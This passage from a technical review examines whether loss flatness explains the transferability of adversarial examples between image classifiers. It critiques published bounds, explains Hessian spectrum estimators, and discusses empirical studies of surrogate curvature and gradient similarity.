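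$$\varepsilon_K = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{d}{2}\log\Big(1 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{\rho^2}\big(1 + \sqrt{\log K / d}\,\big)^2\Big) + \log\frac{K}{\delta} + \tilde{O}(1)}{2(K - 1)}}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\epsilon$ is the attack's budget.

Flatness helps the attack generalise only from the $K$ surrogates to other models drawn from $P_S$, which is a narrower role than the paper's title suggests. $D$ accounts for the difference between $P_S$ and the target's distribution, and flattening the loss around one image does not reduce it. With a single surrogate, as in most of the attacks on one ResNet-50, the bound is undefined because the denominator of $\varepsilon_K$ is zero.

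The bound becomes informative only slowly as surrogates are added. For a 224 × 224 colour image and a radius $\rho$ equal to $\epsilon$, ten surrogates give an $\varepsilon_K$ of about 54. In one version of the theorem the loss cannot exceed 1, and reducing $\varepsilon_K$ to 1 would take about 26,000 surrogates. A larger radius shrinks $\varepsilon_K$ but makes the first term harder to keep small.

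The version with a loss between 0 and 1 also shows how little $D$ explains. It defines

$$D = \sup_{x''} \big|R_T(x'') - R_S(x'')\big|$$

over all the images that fool the surrogates. The theorem then limits the gap between surrogates and target on one image by the largest gap on any such image, which is true by definition. The paper acknowledges that the terms involving the target cannot be computed, and uses them as a guide to choosing varied surrogates. For different architectures, it assumes a larger family of functions with one parameter space that contains all of them. That lets the mathematics compare a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, but it does not make $D$ small.

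### Whether flatness is enough

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, argue directly against the common view. They claim that greater flatness does not guarantee better transfer, and support this with a bound on the difference in loss between the target and the surrogate, $D(x) = L_{target}(x) - L_{surrogate}(x)$. For an attack perturbation $\delta$ with a small norm,

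$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\delta)^2\big] \le\ & \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2 + C\|\delta\|_2^2\,\|\nabla D(x)\|_2^2\big] \\ & + (1 + C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|_2^2\,\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta)\|_2^2\big] \\ & + 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|_2^2 \sum_i \big|\nabla_x^2 L(x+\delta)\big|_{ii}\Big]\end{aligned}$$

where $L$ without a label is the surrogate's loss. The first line depends on how much the models already differ on clean images, and the attacker cannot change it by moving the image. The second line is the slope at the adversarial example and the third is the curvature.

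The bound rests on five assumptions: the probability density of natural images is bounded; the gradient of that density is also bounded; adversarial images are less probable than natural ones; the adversarial example's loss is at least as high on the surrogate as on the target; and the surrogate is a ResNet-like network built from linear layers and rectifier units.

Fan and colleagues reason that a small slope does not make the whole bound small, because an example with a small slope can still have a large curvature. They illustrate this with $\sin(x^2)$. Its slope is zero at both $x = 0$ and $x = \sqrt{\pi/2}$, but its second derivative has size 2 at the first point and 6.28 at the second. The sum of the sizes of the slope and the second derivative is smallest at about $x = 0.81$, where the slope is 1.28.

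This claim is narrower than it sounds, because curvature is a common measure of sharpness. The bound implies that the attacker should want a small curvature as well as a small slope. Apart from the difference between the models, every term in the bound measures a form of flatness.

#### Problems in the proof

An upper bound cannot show that a sharp example transfers badly, since the true gap may be far below the bound. The bound also doesn't need the curvature term on which the argument depends. That term comes from a cross term between the surrogate's and the target's gradients, which the proof assumes do not oppose each other. Under that assumption, the cross term can only reduce the gap, so leaving it out gives a smaller bound with no second derivatives.

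Two other steps are wrong as printed. The constant $C$ is first defined as the largest ratio of $p(x)$ to $p(x+\delta)$, where $p$ is the density of natural images. The assumption that adversarial images are less probable makes this ratio at least 1, but the proof replaces it with an expression that is at most 1. Fixing this requires a separate limit on how improbable adversarial images can be. The final step treats the square of a sum as no larger than the sum of the squares, which is false when both terms are 1. Doubling the sum of the squares would fix this error.

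The bound also requires $\|\delta\|_2^2$ to be small, but these perturbations are not small by that measure. If every colour channel of every pixel in a 224 × 224 image changes by 16/255, $\|\delta\|_2^2$ is about 593, and this multiplies every slope and curvature term. Fan and colleagues reply that an iterative attack takes small steps, but the theorem concerns the total perturbation.

#### Three images with the same loss

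The claim itself is still correct, and the four-pixel models are enough to prove it. The images below are all within the attacker's budget, and the surrogate gives each a score of −0.2 and a loss of 0.80.

| Image | Slope over pixels | Slope over weights | Target's score | Fools the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, −0.05, −0.05, 0) | 4.40 | 0.048 | −0.20 | Yes |
| (0.1125, 0.0125, 0.0125, −0.1875) | 4.40 | 0.121 | 1.30 | No |
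| (0.05, −0.033, −0.033, −0.033) | 4.40 | 0.042 | 0.07 | No |

The surrogate's loss has the same input-space gradient and Hessian at all three images, so no measure of flatness based on them can predict which image will transfer. Weight-space flatness does better, since it ranks the second image as by far the sharpest. But it also ranks the third image as flatter than the first, and the third does not fool the target, even though it is the flattest in weight space of all the images in the budget with this loss.

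A linear model with one mismatched weight is enough to show that neither kind of flatness guarantees transfer, even when comparing images with equal loss on the surrogate. It doesn't show how often flatness fails to produce transfer in deep networks.

The papers that claim to prove the value of flatness are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues' argument for AWT requires a target close to the surrogate in weight space. The common weakness bound requires flatness and nearby optima on the targets themselves, and the 2025 bound requires $D$ to be small. Under those conditions, a flatter example has a better guarantee, but it will not necessarily transfer better.

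#### What the attack adds

The attack that Fan and colleagues build on their bound, TPA, seeks flatness. It maximises

$$L(x') - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\,\|\nabla_x L(x' + n)\|_2$$

with $n$ drawn uniformly from a box around the image. They argue that penalising the slope throughout a neighbourhood also keeps the curvature down, unlike earlier attacks that penalise it at a single point. They count PGN among the earlier attacks, but PGN samples the neighbourhood too, and the two objectives are nearly the same.

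With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, TPA succeeded 93.5% of the time on ViT and 91.0% on Swin. The best of the other attacks, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, reached 82.3% and 77.1%. These results support the view that input-space flatness is useful, but the comparison did not include PGN, so they do not show whether the new theory improved on the existing penalty.

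Fan and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 at a budget of 8/255. Success rose and then fell, which they attribute to the attack optimising too much for flatness and too little for the loss. An attacker can therefore put too much weight on flatness. However, the loss on the surrogate also changes with $\lambda$, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of flatness.

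## How the Hessian spectrum of a network is computed

Testing whether flatter surrogates give better attacks requires measuring the curvature of real networks. A ResNet-50's weight-space Hessian would take up 2.6 petabytes at four bytes per entry, and computing every eigenvalue exactly is even less feasible, because the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. The standard estimators only multiply the matrix by vectors.

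Input-space Hessians are smaller. The matrix takes up 91 gigabytes for a 224 × 224 colour image and 38 megabytes for a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image.

### Multiplying by a matrix without storing it

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and $v$ any fixed vector of the same length. Their product $g^\top v$ is a single number that depends on the weights. Differentiating it gives

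$$\nabla_w (g^\top v) = \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} v = Hv$$

because $v$ is constant and the Hessian is symmetric. The software that computed $g$ by backpropagation can run backpropagation again on $g^\top v$. According to Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, this costs the same as one gradient. Apart from rounding, the result is exact, unlike the difference between two nearby gradients that PGN uses.

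Take a loss with two weights, $L(a, b) = 25(a+b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(a-b)^2$. Its gradient is $(50.5a + 49.5b,\ 49.5a + 50.5b)$. With $v = (1, 0)$, the product $g^\top v$ is $50.5a + 49.5b$, and its derivatives are $(50.5, 49.5)$. That is the first column of

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has eigenvalue 100 along $(1, 1)$ and eigenvalue 1 along $(1, -1)$. Recovering a ResNet-50's whole Hessian column by column would take 25.6 million such products. The estimators need far fewer.

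### Power iteration for the top eigenvalue

1. Draw a random vector $v$ and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute $Hv$.
3. Divide the result by its length and use it as the new $v$.
4. Repeat until $v^\top H v$ stops changing. That number is the eigenvalue, and $v$ is its eigenvector.

Each multiplication scales the part of $v$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. Starting from $(1, 0)$, an equal mix of both eigenvectors, the eigenvalue estimate is 50.5. After one multiplication, the part along $(1, 1)$ is 100 times the other and the estimate is 99.99. If the second eigenvalue were 95 instead of 1, reaching the same ratio would take 90 multiplications, but the estimate would stay between 95 and 100 throughout. A second eigenvalue close to the largest therefore affects the accuracy of the eigenvector more than that of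 the eigenvalue.

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so it returns −120 when the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and −120. When the most negative eigenvalue is not the largest in absolute value, one can find it by first subtracting the top eigenvalue from all of them, as *Neumann Optimizer* (2017) describes. For example, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and −20 become 0, −99 and −120. Power iteration then returns −120, and adding 100 back gives −20.

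### Hutchinson's method for the trace

Yao and colleagues warn that the top eigenvalues may not represent a loss surface with millions of dimensions, so they also estimate the trace. Hutchinson's method draws a vector $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, computes $v^\top H v$, and averages over many draws. Expanding the product shows why this works:

$$v^\top H v = \sum_i H_{ii} v_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} H_{ij} v_i v_j$$

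Every $v_i^2$ is 1, so the first sum is the trace. The signs are independent, so the second sum averages to zero.

For the two-weight loss, $v = (1, 1)$ gives 200 and $v = (1, -1)$ gives 2. The average is 101, the correct trace, but a single draw is always off by 99. Single draws are usually more accurate for large networks because many directions contribute to the trace. Vectors with Gaussian entries also work, and the variance of one draw is then $2\sum_i \lambda_i^2$. With these vectors, the typical error per draw is 45% for a trace made up of ten equal eigenvalues and 1.4% for one made up of ten thousand. Traces dominated by a few outlier eigenvalues need the most draws.

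### Lanczos quadrature for the whole density

The eigenvalue density is a histogram with very narrow bars. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, estimate it for networks with more than ten million weights. They replace each of the $p$ eigenvalues with a narrow Gaussian bump $f$ of variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\phi_\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i=1}^{p} f(\lambda_i; t, \sigma^2) = \mathbb{E}\big[v^\top f(H)\, v\big]$$

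Here $f(H)$ is the matrix with the same eigenvectors as $H$ and eigenvalues $f(\lambda_i)$, and $v$ has Gaussian entries of variance $1/p$. This is Hutchinson's method applied to $f(H)$. Nobody can multiply by $f(H)$ directly, but with $u_i$ for the eigenvectors of $H$, each draw equals

$$v^\top f(H)\, v = \sum_{i=1}^{p} (v^\top u_i)^2 f(\lambda_i; t, \sigma^2)$$

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature approximates this sum of millions of terms with a sum of $m$ terms, where $m$ is around 90:

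1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply the latest vector by $H$, subtract the parts that lie along the earlier vectors, and scale what remains to length 1. Continue until there are $m$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$.
3. Form the small matrix $T$ with entries $T_{ij} = v_i^\top H v_j$. Only its diagonal and the entries next to the diagonal differ from zero.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $T$ exactly.
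5. Place a bump at each eigenvalue of $T$, weighted by the square of the first entry of its eigenvector.
6. Repeat with new random vectors and average the curves.

If $f$ were a polynomial of degree at most $2m - 1$, the short sum would equal the long one exactly. A narrow bump is harder to approximate with a polynomial than a wide one, so resolving the spectrum more finely takes more steps.

With too few steps, the method produces values that are not eigenvalues of $H$. On the two-weight loss, starting from $(1, 0)$ with $m = 1$, $T$ is the single number 50.5, so the estimated density has one bump there, although the eigenvalues are 100 and 1. The second step multiplies $(1, 0)$ by $H$ and subtracts $50.5 \times (1, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 49.5)$, or $(0, 1)$ after normalization. Now $T$ equals $H$, and the density has bumps at 100 and 1, each with weight one half.

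To check the method, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a network with 15,910 weights, small enough to compute its Hessian spectrum exactly. With $\sigma^2 = 10^{-5}$, 80 steps reduced the quadrature error to the limit of double-precision arithmetic, about $10^{-14}$. They used 90 steps in their larger experiments. Most of the computation is in the Hessian-vector products, and they computed each one over the entire training set. One random draw for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet took about half as long as training the network. Storing 90 vectors for a ResNet-50 takes 9.2 gigabytes.

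The method estimates the positions of outlying eigenvalues much more accurately than their number. One eigenvalue in a ResNet-50 accounts for a 25-millionth of the area under the curve. Its weight in a single draw, $(v^\top u_i)^2$, varies randomly, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean. Averaging ten draws still leaves an error of around 45% in the height of an isolated bump.

### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

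Ghorbani and colleagues found that more than 99.99% of a trained network's eigenvalues were close to zero, so the loss is almost flat in nearly all directions. A few outliers lay far above the rest. In a ResNet-32, large negative eigenvalues dominated before training but disappeared within 400 steps. Earlier work on small networks had found roughly as many outliers as classes, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that this pattern depended on batch normalisation. The outliers grew large and moved far from the bulk of the eigenvalues without it, but mostly stayed close with it.

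The top eigenvalue does not measure the bulk, the many eigenvalues near zero, which can still add up to a large share of the curvature. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, they made up almost half of the summed absolute curvature.

The trace has the opposite problem, because positive and negative curvatures cancel. For a ResNet-18 at the end of ImageNet training, Ghorbani and colleagues report totals of 0.449 for the positive eigenvalues and 0.434, in absolute value, for the negative ones. The trace would be only about 2% of the combined absolute curvature. A small trace can therefore reflect cancellation rather than flatness.

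### From eigenvalues to weight perturbations

At a stationary point, the top eigenvalue determines the worst rise in loss from a weight change of length $\rho$, and the trace determines the average rise. To second order, a weight change $v$ changes the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}v^\top H v$. If the top eigenvalue is positive, the worst rise is $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{max}$, with $v$ along the top eigenvector. The average rise over random directions is $\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(2p)$, where $p$ is the number of weights, because $vv^\top$ averages to $\rho^2/p$ times the identity matrix. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) interprets the two quantities in the same way. For two weights, with eigenvalues of 100 and 1 and $\rho = 0.05$, the worst rise is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0025 \times 100 = 0.125$ and the average rise is $0.0025 \times 101 / 4 \approx 0.063$.

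The gap is a factor of two because there are only two weights. Suppose a ResNet-50 had a top eigenvalue of 100 and a trace of 5,000. The worst rise at $\rho = 0.05$ would still be 0.125, but the average rise would be 0.00000024. Random noise has to be much larger to raise the loss noticeably. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight, which moves this network a distance of about 25, would raise the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.005^2 \times 5{,}000 = 0.0625$ on average. So the trace is the relevant measure for attacks that add random noise, and the extreme eigenvalues are more relevant for attacks that search for the worst direction.

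The formula for the worst rise in loss fails at an adversarial example if the gradient is not zero, which is usually the case. The formula for the average rise over random directions still holds, because the gradient's contribution averages to zero. At an exact stationary point, the gradient is zero and cannot give the worst-case direction, so the eigenvector from power iteration is needed instead.

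The attacker's worst case is a fall in the loss on the adversarial image, so the most negative eigenvalue matters rather than the top one.

### Which Hessian a paper reports

Papers on transfer use the word "Hessian" for at least three different matrices.

| Derivatives over | Loss | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Clean training images | Whether training left the surrogate in a flat region | How the loss behaves at an adversarial example |
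| Weights | The adversarial example | Whether the attack depends on the surrogate's exact weights | Whether the target differs in the directions that matter |
| Pixels | The adversarial example | How the slope changes as the image moves | Whether the target's loss is high nearby |

Gubri and colleagues computed the Hessian of the clean training loss with respect to the weights, using 10,000 training images. Of the three Hessians, this is the only one for which formulas that assume a stationary point are roughly right, but it is also the least directly related to the attack. For the two Hessians computed at adversarial examples, a paper should also report the gradient norm.

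*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), a study of defences against transfer attacks, uses yet another Hessian, taken with respect to the pixels of clean images. It averages the top eigenvalue over 100 CIFAR-10 images, which gives a value at least as large as the top eigenvalue of the average Hessian. For example, if one image has curvatures of 100 and 0 along two directions and another has 0 and 100 along the same directions, the average top eigenvalue is 100, while the average matrix has a top eigenvalue of 50. For the same reason, a weight-space Hessian estimated from a small sample of images tends to overstate the top eigenvalue for the full data set, whereas the trace has no such bias.

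Worst-case sharpness has a similar setting, the group size $m$. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) describes a version called $m$-sharpness, in which each group of $m$ examples gets its own worst perturbation. With smaller groups, the perturbation can suit each example better, so the measured sharpness can only go up.

### Changing the curvature without changing the network

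The layer rescaling behind the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised to flatness applies directly to these numbers. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights of two successive layers, and $\alpha$ the positive factor that multiplies the first and divides the second. Differentiating $L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = L(\alpha\theta_1, \theta_2/\alpha)$ twice gives

$$H(\alpha\theta_1, \theta_2/\alpha) = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1} I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I \end{pmatrix} H(\theta_1, \theta_2) \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1} I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I \end{pmatrix}$$

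With $\alpha = 10$, the first layer's curvatures shrink by a factor of 100 and the second layer's grow by the same factor.

Consider a network with one weight per layer, an input of 1 and a desired output of 1. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$ for positive weights, and both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ fit perfectly. Their Hessians are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 1 \\ 1 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

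with top eigenvalues of 2 and 100.01. An attack would produce the same adversarial examples from either version.

Looking at the whole spectrum does not avoid the problem. Dinh and colleagues prove that in deeper networks one can make many eigenvalues arbitrarily large at once. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) deliberately inflates the spectrum to make published models hard to retrain for harmful purposes while leaving their outputs unchanged.

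Batch normalisation causes a similar problem. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by $c$ has practically no effect, because the layer rescales its input. Since $L(cw) = L(w)$, the Hessian satisfies $H(cw) = H(w)/c^2$. If these weights double during extra training, the loss looks four times flatter even if the network behaves the same.

Comparing Hessian eigenvalues between architectures can also mislead. Yao and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation. Removing it lowered the top eigenvalue from about 150 to 100 and accuracy from 92.01% to 87.27%.

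### Confident predictions look flat

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Write $\pi$ for the vector of these probabilities. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is

$$\mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$$

which goes to zero as one probability approaches 1. With two classes and a score $s$ for one of them, it reduces to $\sigma(s)\sigma(-s)$. That equals 0.25 at $s = 0$ and 0.000045 at $s = 10$. Adding 10 to the score through a bias makes the curvature over the pixels of a linear classifier thousands of times smaller, although the slope of the score is exactly the same.

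A network can have lower curvature even when its scores change more steeply with the input. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by five turns a score of 2 into 10 without changing the predicted labels. The squared length of the weight vector grows by a factor of 25, but $\sigma(s)\sigma(-s)$ falls from 0.105 to 0.000045, so the input-space curvature, which is their product, becomes 92 times smaller. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues that this happens in ordinary training. As the weights grow to reduce the loss, the Hessian behaves like a polynomial in the weights times a shrinking exponential, and the exponential dominates. A lower top eigenvalue or trace may therefore mean only that the network fits its training images more confidently.

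The effect is just as misleading when the surrogate is confidently wrong, as the attacker wants it to be. Suppose a large perturbation lowered the four-pixel surrogate's score to −10. The loss would be 10 and the curvature over the pixels 0.003, so the loss would look very flat. But the slope would be 8, so moving the image back by 0.5 along the gradient would lower the loss by 4.

### Input Hessians with no negative curvature

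For networks built from linear layers and rectifiers, the logits are a linear function of the image inside each small region of input space. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) uses this to derive the input Hessian in closed form. If $A_x$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $a_k$ its row for class $k$, then

$$H_x = A_x^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top\big) A_x$$

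and the curvature along any direction $u$ is

$$u^\top H_x u = \sum_k \pi_k (a_k^\top u)^2 - \Big(\sum_k \pi_k\, a_k^\top u\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the logits' slopes along $u$, weighted by the probabilities, and a variance cannot be negative. The input Hessian is therefore positive semidefinite (no eigenvalue is below zero) everywhere except on the boundaries between regions, where it does not exist. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that it has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are classes. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the maximum is actually one fewer, so at most 9 of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero for a CIFAR-10 network.

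This does not make the loss convex, as the 2018 paper also points out, because the loss can bend downwards at the boundaries. Suppose the loss near an adversarial example is close to $5 - 10|a|$, where $a$ is the distance along some direction. The example sits on a sharp peak, but the second derivative on either side is about zero, so a Hessian-vector product computed by backpropagation would miss the peak. Two gradients taken 0.1 either side of the peak differ by −20, which over a distance of 0.2 gives a curvature of −100.

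Rounded peaks such as $5 - 50a^2$, which illustrate why flat maxima should transfer, therefore cannot occur inside one region of a rectifier network. In such a network, a large top eigenvalue at an adversarial example means that the loss curves upwards, which is not a problem for an attacker. Detecting a peak requires measuring how far the loss falls over a finite distance. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) includes the same positive-semidefinite result in its theory of transfer attacks, so that part of the theory applies only to rectifier networks.

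Vision transformers usually have smooth activations and attention layers, so their input Hessians can have negative eigenvalues. Weight-space Hessians can too, even in a rectifier network, because the logits contain products of weights from different layers and so are not jointly linear in the weights.

### Scale-adjusted sharpness

One remedy for rescaling is to measure each weight's movement relative to its size. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness for this purpose. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) gives the general form as

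$$\max_{\|T_w^{-1} v\|_p \le \rho} L(w + v) - L(w)$$

where $T_w$ is a matrix that depends on the weights and $p$ here names the norm. If $T_w$ is diagonal and holds the absolute values of the weights, the round ball becomes an ellipsoid with more room for large weights, as *SAMSON* (2022) explains. The matching curvature matrix is $T_w H T_w$. For the one-weight-per-layer network, it is the same at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$:

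$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 1 \\ 1 & 100 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

All three estimators still work for the scaled matrix if the vector is multiplied by $T_w$ before each Hessian-vector product and the result is multiplied by $T_w$ again. The trace of the scaled matrix is $\sum_i H_{ii} w_i^2$, which is the sum of the importance scores behind RaPA.

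The version in practical use is only partly scale-invariant, according to *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, because it adds a small constant to each weight's size and leaves the biases unscaled. Another version scales each layer by its overall norm, which handles the rescaling of whole layers but not of single units within a layer. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes the general problem of rescaling as unsolved.

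Adaptive sharpness also does not correct for the effect of confident predictions. To do that, one can compare surrogates at the same loss or measure how steeply the logits themselves change, as CORTA does with respect to the weights. *ASAM* recommends adaptive sharpness because it correlates better with accuracy on new data, but that correlation does not establish that it predicts transfer.

### Settings that change the result

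Two groups reached opposite conclusions about the effect of residual connections on a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing the connections moved all the eigenvalues towards zero, while Yao and colleagues found that removing them raised the top eigenvalue and the trace. Both used Lanczos quadrature, but Ghorbani and colleagues compared the networks at step 40,000, whereas Yao and colleagues chose the best of several learning rates for each network and followed it throughout training. It is unclear whether this difference explains the disagreement, but a Hessian value is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers obtained it.

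| What to report | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Images: how many, and whether clean or adversarial | Small samples tend to inflate the top eigenvalue |
| Loss and gradient length at the same point | Without them, confidence can pass for flatness |
| Weight norms, or a scale-adjusted measure | Rescaling changes the curvature but not the network |
| Weight decay in the loss | A penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-4}\|w\|^2$ adds 2,556 to a ResNet-50's trace |
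| Batch-normalisation mode | In training mode, each image's loss depends on the rest of its batch |
| Pixel scale, for input Hessians | Curvature is 65,025 times larger on a 0-to-1 scale than on 0 to 255 |
| Steps, random draws and bump width | Too few steps or draws can misplace eigenvalues or misstate the trace |

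## What Hessian measurements show about flatness and transfer

In most studies that measure curvature, flatter surrogates and flatter adversarial examples transfer better, though there are clear exceptions. In nearly every comparison, something else changed along with the curvature.

### Three kinds of ResNet-50

Gubri and colleagues made the most direct measurements in their work on LGV. On 10,000 training images, they computed the top eigenvalue and trace of the weight-space Hessian for the original ResNet-50, for the individual networks that LGV saves, and for LGV-SWA, the average of those networks. They also measured how much the loss rose when they moved the weights a distance of 100 in random directions. The last column gives the rise expected from the trace, $r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2p$ with $r = 100$.

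| Surrogate | Top eigenvalue | Trace | Measured rise | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 558 ± 57 | 16,258 ± 725 | 6.67 | 3.18 |
| Individual LGV network | 168 ± 127 | 4,295 ± 517 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| LGV-SWA | 30 ± 1 | 1,837 ± 70 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The predicted rise in loss is close to the measured rise for LGV-SWA but only about half of it for the original network, whose loss evidently stops being quadratic well before a distance of 100. The trace and the measured rise are not independent evidence, because the rise along random directions depends on the trace to second order.

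The trace also gives a rough idea of how much random noise each network tolerates. For the same average rise in loss, the noise could be three times as large on LGV-SWA as on the original network. In the attacks, the noise that worked best was twice as large on LGV-SWA as on the original network.

Part of the difference in curvature may come from the scale of the weights. The Hessian trace of LGV-SWA is about a ninth of the original model's. If LGV's extra training tripled the weights that feed into batch-normalisation layers, their curvature would fall by a factor of nine without any change in the network's outputs. The loss would also rise less over a fixed distance, because that distance would be a smaller fraction of the weights' length. A scale-adjusted measure would settle the question, but these comparisons use raw curvature and raw distance.

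Confidence is a less likely explanation. LGV-SWA has a higher test loss than the original network (1.128 compared with 0.945), and a network that fits its images less closely would normally look more curved.

### Flatter on both surfaces, but worse at transfer

The individual LGV networks are the main exception. The original network was generally a better surrogate than any of them, even though its trace was almost four times as large.

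Flatness in input space does not explain the exception either. In Gubri and colleagues' plots of the loss over images, examples made on an individual LGV network lay on broader maxima than those made on the original network. The individual networks were therefore flatter in both weight space and input space, but their examples still transferred worse.

LGV-SWA transferred far better than the original model despite being less accurate (72.17% compared with 76.14%), so lower accuracy may not be what made these models poor surrogates.

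Experiments with random noise also suggest looking beyond the flatness of a single network. Gubri and colleagues moved a surrogate's weights along one random direction and ran the whole attack on the resulting network. Transfer got worse the further they moved the weights, and none of the ten directions they tried helped. Noise improved transfer only when they drew new noise at each step of the attack. The benefit therefore comes from the variation between steps, not from finding a nearby network that is a better surrogate.

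### Curvature during training

In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues tracked the top eigenvalue and trace of the weight-space Hessian throughout the training of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Both fell abruptly at the two learning-rate cuts, just as transfer success peaked. Afterwards, the training loss kept falling, while sharpness slowly increased and transfer declined.

The sudden drops in curvature are weak evidence for flatness. Cutting the learning rate usually also lowers the training loss sharply, and a network that fits its images more confidently can look flatter for that reason alone. The slow rise afterwards is more convincing, because the loss was still falling and growing confidence should have lowered the curvature. Even so, the evidence comes from a single training schedule.

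SAM is a more direct test because it changes the training objective to favour flatness, and it produced better surrogates. However, it may not work by flattening the loss in input space. Gubri and colleagues got the best results by combining SAM with RAP, which searches for flat regions of input space, and concluded that the two act on distinct factors. If SAM helped only by making adversarial examples flatter, adding RAP should have brought little further benefit.

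### When smoothness and gradient similarity conflict

A surrogate can have a smooth loss and still point the attack in the wrong direction. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, examine this problem by measuring two properties of each surrogate. (They are a different group from the one behind *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*.) The first property is the average top eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the image, where a lower value means a smoother model:

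$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{max}\big(\nabla_x^2 L(x, y; w)\big)\big]$$

The second is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients:

$$S = \frac{\nabla_x L_{surrogate} \cdot \nabla_x L_{target}}{\|\nabla_x L_{surrogate}\|_2\, \|\nabla_x L_{target}\|_2}$$

The four-pixel models show how flatness and similarity can conflict. The original surrogate, with weights $(4, 4, 4, 4)$, has a similarity of 0.5 to the target. Changing its weights to $(1, 1, 1, 2)$ makes its maximum curvature about nine times lower but reduces the similarity to 0.19. A step of length 0.5 along the new surrogate's gradient lowers the target's score by 0.76, compared with 2 for the original.

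Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why surrogates trained on very small adversarial perturbations give better transfer than ordinary ones, but transfer peaks and then declines as the perturbations grow. They found that larger training perturbations kept making the loss smoother but also kept reducing gradient similarity. These measurements suggest that the gain in smoothness mattered more at first and the loss of similarity mattered more later. Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity falls because adversarial training images are unlike natural ones, so the surrogate learns from different data than the target.

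They then examined other ways of training a surrogate, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet:

| Training method | Smoothness | Gradient similarity | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, small perturbations | Better | Worse | Better |
| Adversarial, large perturbations | Better still | Worse still | Worse |
| Data augmentation | Mixed | Worse | Worse |
| Penalties on input gradients | Best | Weaker than SAM | Good, but not always better than SAM |
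| SAM | Better | Best | Good |

The augmentation methods included blending images, masking patches and softening labels. Combining SAM with a penalty on input gradients improved both properties and produced the best surrogates.

These results are evidence against the idea that training methods such as SAM improve transfer mainly by making the loss flatter in input space. Zhang and colleagues found that regularising the weights smooths the loss in input space, but they describe the effect as marginal and unstable. Methods that act directly on the input smoothed the loss faster and more reliably, but SAM sometimes gave better transfer even though its loss was less smooth. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SAM's gradients being more similar to those of other networks.

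Their theoretical lower bound on the probability of transfer also depends on both gradient similarity and curvature. Part of the bound falls in proportion to $\sqrt{2 - 2S}$, the distance between the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1. The bound uses the lowest similarity and the highest curvature over the data, so it is much more pessimistic than the average values would suggest.

It also relies on the curvature at clean images to describe the loss some distance away. In a rectifier network, that can miss the most important changes. For example, the loss might be completely flat around the clean image, so that the Hessian there is zero, and rise steeply only after the attack crosses into another linear region.

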